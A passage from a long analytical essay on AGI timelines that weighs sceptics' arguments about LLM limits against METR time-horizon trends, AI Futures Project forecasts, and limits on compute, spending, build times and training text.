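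The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 and the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December came after both statements. They are some evidence against Byrnes's view, because in a long proof a model has to build on intermediate results that are not in its weights. He will lose a good part of his argument if mathematicians find new concepts in the proofs and build on those, but not if the proofs turn out to be ingenious arrangements of known techniques.

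### The physical world

LeCun considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He uses the term for systems that learn how the physical world works and can predict the results of their own actions. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that LLMs do very well at code and mathematics, according to the Chinese-language IT之家 article *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He said this is because those subjects consist of predictable sequences, whereas most events in the world are much harder to predict than the next word.

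He also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a job without any training for it. An LLM that could do either would be strong evidence against his view. The results of 2026 have not changed his mind, because most of the successes were in areas where he expects LLMs to do well.

LeCun supports this with a calculation reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (pieces of text about a word long), or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

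But the child and the model take in about the same amount of data, so quantity can't explain the difference between them. The argument has to rest on what the data contain. Text plausibly leaves out a lot about how objects behave, but people who are blind from birth miss nearly all of those 115 terabytes and reason perfectly well. Current models also train on more than text. Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, AGI in the usual sense only requires cognitive tasks. An AI that could do every desk job but couldn't fold a shirt would meet that definition, and it could arrive soon.

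### Chollet after ARC-AGI-3

In 2024, Chollet argued that LLMs could not adapt to anything new. By late 2025 his criticism was more specific, and he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization" (Chollet, 2025). According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he also saw the field moving on from scale, towards systems that adapt to new problems and work out their own solutions. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, LLMs lack efficient learning, and scaling doesn't supply it if each new skill still takes a huge number of examples.

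Chollet thinks OpenAI spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate similar ones. In a March 2026 article that a user reposted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called this "preemptive brute forcing", meaning trying to guess every possible task in advance. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to go unsolved for about a year, or less if laboratories targeted it. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved it in six months with the adapted setup.

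Astra did not play the games by brute force, so any brute force must have happened in training. On the standard setup, ARC Prize paid about $48,000 to run it at medium reasoning effort and $26,000 at maximum effort, where it also scored much higher. Maximum effort cost less because Astra needed fewer actions to solve each game, which would not happen if it were just trying things until something worked.

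Chollet is right that preparation should count as part of what it takes to learn a skill. But it should count for people too, and the human testers had a lifetime of experience with games and puzzles. The cleanest test would come when ARC Prize releases its next format. If models immediately do well on something that is easy for people and that no laboratory could have practised for, little of his objection will remain.

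### The bear case

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, made a broader case against LLMs in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). He denied that they have strong and weak subjects as people do. In his view, they can do particular tasks whose solutions are in their training data, and close variants of those tasks, but may fail at something very similar. They lack what he calls genuine agency, the ability to stay on course when a problem has become much more complex than any template they have memorised. Larger models have more templates, which he thinks mostly lets them fool people for longer.

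Ruthenis expected that LLMs would not "solve" mathematics, and said that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. Later in 2025, in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, he dropped this condition. He now thought that LLMs could basically automate formal mathematics without becoming AGI. They can consider far more information at once than a human and know a vast number of obscure theorems, so they often don't need a new idea where a human would. He put the probability at 80% that LLMs never become AGI and their development ends somewhere disappointing, and at 15% that they already are AGI or will become it.

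He changed his position on mathematics before the 2026 results, so the change was not an excuse, but it does leave fewer ways to show that his view is wrong. A commenter on the earlier post complained that what would change his mind was practically AGI already. Another defended him, saying that the tests models still fail are close to AGI, and that unfortunately we may not be able to tell that AGI is imminent until the last moment.

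He also predicted that reports of AI systems innovating on their own would turn out to be misleading, because people choose a problem they already know is promising and then pick out the right answer from many wrong ones. This looks much less convincing now. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, quotes reports of several discoveries that began with generic prompts. For the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that expertise can go unnoticed in the choice of problem, the training and the checking. But it took no expertise to choose the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Ruthenis could reply that a proof is not an innovation in his sense,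 but he admits that he can't define the word precisely, so this would be hard to settle.

### Training on one task after another

Ruthenis's prediction that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" held up better. At the start of 2025, the method was producing rapid gains wherever a program could check the answer, as with mathematics exercises or code that has to pass tests. Many people hoped that habits learned there, such as checking one's work or abandoning a failing approach, would carry over to messy tasks that a program can't check. During 2025 the gains carried over less than optimists had hoped, and developers responded by training models on the messy tasks directly, paying experts to demonstrate the work and building simulated workplaces for models to practise in. Byrnes puts the spending on training data at billions of dollars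 a year.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who moved slightly towards longer timelines because of the effort laboratories put into teaching models particular jobs. Millidge took this effort as a sign that the models "still lack the critical core of learning". Patel argues that teaching models every job beforehand is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

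The dilemma is weaker than it sounds. A company that expects a much better learner in three years needs something to sell in the meantime. It may also hope that practice on thousands of tasks will eventually produce a general learner, although this approach had disappointing results in 2025.

Training on each task in turn doesn't count as general reasoning, which by definition has to work in situations unlike those seen in training, but it can be a very good substitute. Byrnes notes that one standard training set contained about two billion lines of code, which would take a person a hundred years to read, day and night. He thinks someone who had read it all could complete the eight-hour programming tasks in METR's tests by combining things they already knew, without learning anything new. Within an area that the training data cover densely enough, the difference between task-by-task training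 and general reasoning has almost no practical effect.

Timelines depend partly on how many kinds of task are left and whether each new one takes less work than the last. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and seven months later the top scores had reached only 40–50%, by Knoop's account in the reposted article. ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to almost solved in about six months, although the format had changed completely. This faster progress could mean that something carries over from one kind of task to the next, or that laboratories spent more on preparation each time. It is hard to tell which from outside.

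Practice before release cannot substitute for later learning when nobody can prepare the material, because the knowledge exists only inside one company or does not exist yet. Byrnes observes that LLMs are most likely to fail in strange private codebases with many interconnected parts. In jobs like that, a model would have to learn after its release.

### Would a small addition be enough?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that longer context windows might replace continual learning, because a model with a year of its own work in context would not need to change its weights. Byrnes objects that this supplies information but not understanding. If someone gave a Stone Age man a database of a thousand textbooks and asked him to design a cheaper laser scanner, he would not know what to look up and would not understand what he found.

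That is persuasive for a new field of science, but less so for an ordinary office job, where most of what an employee learns in the first year is information, such as where the files are, what the client rejected last time and whom to ask. A model that already understands accounting can read a note about a client and use it. Byrnes thinks that even packing groceries involves a feel for the work that comes only with practice, so he would presumably say that notes are not enough for office work either. But if notes cover most of what most jobs require, AI could do a very large share of office work without continual learning in his sense.

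Developers could also add something that changes the weights. One of Byrnes's critics pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method the AI company Sakana published in February 2026. In it, a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the LLM's weights, without the usual training. Byrnes called it a cool idea but did not accept it as real continual learning, which in his view must add new ways of thinking and keep building on them indefinitely.

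A cruder proposal is to let a million copies of a model work for a week and train the next model on what they learned. Byrnes expects such a model to absorb its own mistakes, reason from them and get steadily worse. The obvious answer is to train only on conclusions that have passed an outside check, such as an experiment or a proof. This should work where checking is easy, but elsewhere the proposal faces the same difficulty as reinforcement learning did in 2025.

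Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will be ordinary computer code that updates a network's weights. If that code is easy to add to an LLM, short timelines would remain plausible even though Byrnes would be right that imitation doesn't produce continual learning.

The sceptics' track record also counts against them. They cited block puzzles and ARC as things LLMs could not do, and models mastered both within a few years. Ruthenis replies that a particular failure may disappear in the next generation, but failures of the same general kind persist, and every new model still falls for some simple trick question. He may be right, but this doesn't help predict what next year's models will fail at. One commenter on Byrnes's March post had long argued that learning from context alone would never be enough. The commenter still thought so, but admitted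 that this way of thinking had led to worse predictions, and now leaned towards betting that occasional retraining and other small changes would suffice.

### How many researchers share the doubt?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research. In its survey, 76% of the 475 respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

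The survey is old for this field, since respondents answered before models solved the second and third ARC tests and before the mathematical results of 2026. The wording also leaves open what counts as a current approach. Some respondents may have had in mind only larger models trained on more text, which hardly anyone now proposes as the whole route to AGI. And the question was whether scaling would be enough, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 from an LLM with an added continual-learning component could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who expected it in 2070.

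## If scaling is enough, how soon could AGI arrive?

In "The case for AGI by 2030", published in March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He expected four drivers of progress to keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking before each answer, and scaffolding that lets a model work as an agent.

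Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored this forecast in October 2026. The four drivers were still working, and his trend-based predictions of AI abilities at the end of 2026 were too modest. Forecasters with the best records on world events had underestimated progress even more. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

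This is good evidence that scaling still works, but it doesn't give a date, because a list of drivers of progress doesn't specify an endpoint. A forecaster also has to choose a measure of ability, fit its growth, decide what level counts as the milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach it. If the measure is M today and doubles every d months, and the milestone is L, the wait is d × log₂(L/M) months.

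The logarithm makes the forecast much less sensitive to errors in the milestone than to errors in the doubling time. Setting the milestone ten times too low leaves out only 3.3 doublings, but if the true doubling time is twice the fitted one, the whole wait doubles. The formula also assumes that the measure captures everything the milestone requires, which can't be checked by fitting the curve better.

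### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits an S-shaped curve showing how the chance of success changes as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The AI usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

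A model with a two-hour horizon can consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, 2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over the six years to early 2025. Growth then sped up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of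 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

If the milestone is, for example, a working year of 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 50-fold from a 40-hour week, which is 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that takes 20 months and ends in mid-2028. At the older rate of seven months each, it takes until early 2030. If the milestone is ten working years instead, the faster trend reaches it in mid-2029, only a year later.

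People who forecast with these trends have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was a little over two. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and an 80th percentile of about 40. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. A horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, by November is at the top of her January range.

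The individual measurements are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. The November update adds longer ones. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could still shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which, by the formula above, would move the estimated arrival date by about four months.

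However, increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not always take the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth therefore took less improvement in ability than it seemed to. This does not obviously affect recent growth, since models' horizons passed 30 minutes some time ago and the relationship is close to a straight line outside that range.

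### Which tasks?

The choice of tasks matters more. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models have poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Work inside AI companies also looks harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with those based on what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

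A constant 33-fold gap would not change the date much. It equals about five doublings, so AI would reach a given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam's more damaging point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the horizon on real work has a longer doubling time, and the METR trend can't be used to predict when that work will be automated. But four months is a short period to judge from, and staff may give AI messier jobs as it improves, which would lower the measured growth.

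METR's newest tasks suggest one reason for the gap. In one task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and no program can check the answers.

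### Is any horizon long enough?

The working-year milestone was only an assumption. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, had to make a similar choice when it based its forecasts on METR's horizons. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought this required, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

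By August the group considered this a serious weakness. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does.

That doubt can make the forecast shorter or longer. People can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so for AI to match people by a particular date, growth has to become faster than exponential before then. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months, and the horizon would become infinite in late 2029. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than this kind of curve.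 But the doubling time has roughly halved since then, so the question is open again.

However, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria for success. METR compares its human timings to what a new hire or a freelancer could do, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. A model might complete ten-year projects of this kind and still be poor at a job that depends on months of learning inside one company. Someone who thinks continual learning is the main obstacle to AGI has good reason to expect this. In that case, even a very long horizon wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, because the tasks don't test that kind of learning.

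### Counting in coding speed

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, a measure with a clearer endpoint. It is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the group's simple model uses the excess over 1, which it assumes grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2x, a threshold of 20x for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1x. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, the wait is 21 months from August 2026, so an Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the excess doubles every ten months instead, the wait is 42 months and the date moves to early 2030.

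The same sum with other inputs shows which of them matter:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Threshold | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | early 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | spring 2030 |

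The 32x comes from the group's full model, which does not take the threshold as an input. Switching to that model delays the forecast arrival by less than four months, so the group's main uncertainty about horizons, where to set the threshold, hardly matters here. The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4x. A METR study found only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

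The five-month doubling time also depends heavily on what Anthropic's employees said. Their estimates rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean the excess over 1x doubled every two months. After correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period, the group got about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five, partly out of deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth. Employees may well exaggerate, but the growth rate is only wrong if they have come to exaggerate more. The two surveys are also not quite alike, because the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The doubling time is so uncertain that 2028 and 2030 are both easy to defend.

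The group also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company and guesses what level of revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder. This method, the uplift method and the time-horizon method gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is only weak support, because the same three people guessed the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but concede they may have leaned towards dates they already believed.

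### What if some of the work never goes away?

The full model includes an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of capability. Such curves level off at a ceiling, which the group sets above 100% so that AI can do every coding task at some finite level of capability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI, "which we think is unrealistic". This choice builds in an answer to whether LLMs have a fundamental limit, so the model's forecasts cannot be evidence on that question.

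The possible uplift depends heavily on how much of the work AI can eventually do. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the uplift is 1/(1 − f). Today's 2x corresponds to half of the work, 10x to 90%, and 20x to 95%. If 10% of the work needs something LLMs can't learn, such as a feel for a strange private codebase, the uplift can never pass 10x, however good the models become at the other 90%. It would follow the forecast for a while, then fall behind and level off without reaching the 20x threshold. Nobody could tell today whether such a limit exists, because with half of the work automated, progress that will stop at 90% can look much like progress that won't.

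A small remainder causes a different problem. If only 1% of the work is beyond AI, the uplift can rise to almost 100x, and the simple model would announce an Automated Coder at 20x. But if that 1% is essential, the company still can't afford to lose its engineers, so by the group's own definition the milestone has not arrived. In both cases, more scaling would not bring it any closer. The forecast would turn into a forecast of when somebody finds a way to automate the remainder. (If AI can do the remaining tasks, only less well than people, the company might accept the loss, and the milestone could still arrive roughly on time.)

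It seems unrealistic that people will always be better than AI at some coding tasks, but a sceptic such as Byrnes agrees that AI will eventually do everything and denies only that LLMs will. The group could reply that effective compute includes better algorithms, and that a new paradigm would be one. The model would then depend on the new paradigm arriving on schedule, as part of a smooth trend, which the sceptics dispute.

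Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead allow for some of this outside the model. Lifland lengthens his forecast to account for unknown limitations. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he cut these to 60% and 80% because he felt they were overconfident. He also suspects that coding uplift could slow if models' judgement and trustworthiness improve more slowly than their technical skill.

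### From coding to everything else

An Automated Coder could replace a company's programmers and still be useless at running a clinical trial or negotiating a contract, so it falls short of AGI. The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than matching capable people. The group places the Superhuman AI Researcher between these two milestones. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

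In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update shortened the forecasts slightly. The forecasts changed greatly on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Since an AI researcher must be able to write code, the 2027 forecast also implies an Automated Coder by the end of that year.

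The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

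The group checked its new date in several ways. Extending the recent growth in research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that employees report for themselves gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

Research taste is the doubtful part. Halstead had cited early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at it, but the tasks had answers that could be checked. Ten days after the November forecast, METR published the results in which no AI-designed evaluation was useful to its staff. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but a company whose AI researchers were this bad at it would want to keep its human researchers.

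The evidence behind the change is also hard to examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecasts are not stable either. In August, Lifland reviewed his forecasts for *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025. The model used at the time had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median had been 2030, and he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. He may well have been right to change his mind, but another surprise could make the date later by just as much.

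All of these dates are conditional. Since August the group has forecast what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group is calling for a pause, or at least a much slower pace, and if companies or governments listen, AGI will come later than these dates even if the forecast is right about the technology. Progress could also slow unintentionally if developers can no longer increase computation at the recent rate.

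## Why could scaling be slow even if it is enough?

If scaling is enough, the number of years until AGI is the orders of magnitude of effective compute still needed divided by the orders of magnitude developers add each year. Most forecasts of short timelines assume that this yearly gain will stay about as large as it has been.

Nobody knows how much more scaling AGI would need, but suppose it needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3.5x, developers gain log₁₀ 4 + log₁₀ 3.5, or about 1.15 orders a year, and six orders take about 5 years. If compute growth falls to 1.4x and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the wait is about 9 years. If algorithmic progress also slows in the same proportion, to about a quarter of its old pace, the wait is about 22 years. The same requirement could therefore put AGI in 2032, 2035 or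 2048, depending on how fast compute grows and algorithms improve.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives several current growth rates. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at 5x a year since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Here is the same illustrative calculation with each rate:

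| Yearly growth in compute | What grows at this rate | Years for six orders, algorithms at 3.5x | Years if algorithmic progress changes in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | Largest training runs | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 4x | OpenAI's total computing power | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2.5x | AI chips sold worldwide | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 1.49x | Chip performance per dollar | 8.4 | 18 |

The compute used in training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. It has done so partly because the leading companies took a growing share of the world's chips, and partly because the runs got longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4x a year and expects it to stop growing around 2027, at about nine months, because longer runs don't make economic sense. Growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

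The 5x figure is also less certain than it looks. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the trend has continued, someone has since trained a model with about eight times as much compute, but outsiders can't confirm it.

### Money

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, and the rest comes from cheaper computation. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training rises 3.5x a year. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, asked how long spending could keep rising.

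OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. By 2024, the largest training systems had about 100,000 faster chips and cost $4–5 billion, and OpenAI's site for 2026 would cost $22–28 billion. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 system was borderline plausible, but he did not expect anyone to pay for the 2030 system unless AI had become much more capable by then.

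If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, a rate Nesov put at 1.4x a year, compared with 3.55x before. From 2022 to 2028, training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold. At 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

The exact date depends on the assumptions. With Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x a year, the second 2,000-fold increase in compute takes 19 years and ends around 2047. A commenter on Nesov's post instead used the supply of chips to estimate growth of 1.56x a year. Nesov calculated that the increase would finish less than three years sooner if chipmakers gave up their large profit margins. He later settled on about 2045, after allowing spending to grow by about 10% a year. In all these versions, compute grows at roughly a third of its earlier pace, measured in orders of magnitude per year.

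Progress would slow some time after compute growth does. Another commenter pointed out that engineers need time to learn how to use much bigger systems, and that researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the hardware they have. If compute growth drops sharply by 2029, this commenter expects progress to become obviously slower only in 2031 or 2032.

The argument applies only if AI does not become a transformative commercial success before about 2029. Nesov did not particularly expect AI to fall short of this, but thought the possibility too serious to dismiss.

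### Building time

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that even companies with enough money may have to wait for the computing power they buy. A company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A $3 billion expansion needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. A $10–30 billion expansion needs a very large data centre and perhaps a power plant, which takes two to three years. An expansion of around $300 billion needs more chip factories than the world has, and building a new one takes four to five years.

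Edelman and Ho estimate that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. (Elsewhere in the same article they write as if it were eight months, and concede that it could be four, so the figure is loose.)

Investors are unlikely to commit a trillion dollars at once to something with such uncertain returns. They are more likely to pay for one expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next, so the longer each expansion takes to build, the later they make the next decision. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push it to around 2035.

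They expected the slowdown to appear first in a company's total compute. Training runs could keep growing at 5x for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their chips. They also acknowledged that lead times can shrink. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal, and a government could shorten lead times further if it treated AI as an emergency project.

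### Do algorithms need more compute too?

The illustrative wait is 9 or 22 years, depending on what happens to algorithmic progress when growth in compute slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress slows too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

In their model, a system's time horizon (how long a task it can complete) depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, A. Algorithms improve at a rate given by

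dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute available for experiments, λ is how much experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If companies split their compute between training and experiments in steady proportions, then C, E and A all follow the growth of total compute. For horizons to have grown at the steady rate that METR measured, horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. If compute growth (in orders of magnitude per year) halves, horizon growth halves.

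Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication of the model, that horizon rises as a power of training compute when the algorithm is held fixed. They compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On a logarithmic graph, the points fell close to parallel straight lines, and this pattern explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after they corrected for how efficiently developers had trained each model. They don't consider the result decisive because it covers only two families and the lines seem to flatten slightly at the top. The comparison also doesn't test the more doubtful assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

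They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

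This forecast started from the old horizon doubling time of seven months, and METR's latest figure is about half that. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute growth would have had to rise from 4x a year to 16x, but neither frontier training compute nor OpenAI's total compute sped up by anything like that much. A likely explanation is that AI now does part of the research, as METR found at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues knew that their model leaves this out, and said it would apply only until AI labour could drive progress by itself.

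At the current, faster rate, horizons would grow from a working week to a month by mid-2027, before any of these slowdowns begin. The slowdowns could therefore delay only later milestones.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the effect of a compute slowdown depends heavily on when it starts. With an earlier set of Kokotajlo's inputs, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. Stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays it to 2039, but stopping that growth at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031.

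### Text

The supply of human-written text is finite too. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Nesov thinks the shortage of training text could start to matter early because many large models are now sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Sparsity saves compute, but the most efficient training then requires more text. When one parameter in 32 is active, a model needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as one that uses all its parameters. Nesov calculates that the ideal amount of training text would be 400 trillion tokens for a model trained with the compute of a 2026 system, and 1,400 trillion for one from 2028. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion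 tokens.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. In experiments on smaller collections, repeating text up to five times worked nearly as well as using the same amount of new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times would supply half of what the 2026 model needs. The 2028 model would need 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, which Nesov doubts would work well.

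Commenters disagreed about how much new text would help. One suspected that huge collections of text are already repetitive in substance, since descriptions of 10,000 churches may just teach a model the same analysis 10,000 times. Another replied that the world contains a vast number of rare things, and that a model keeps improving on those that appear only once in a hundred billion tokens.

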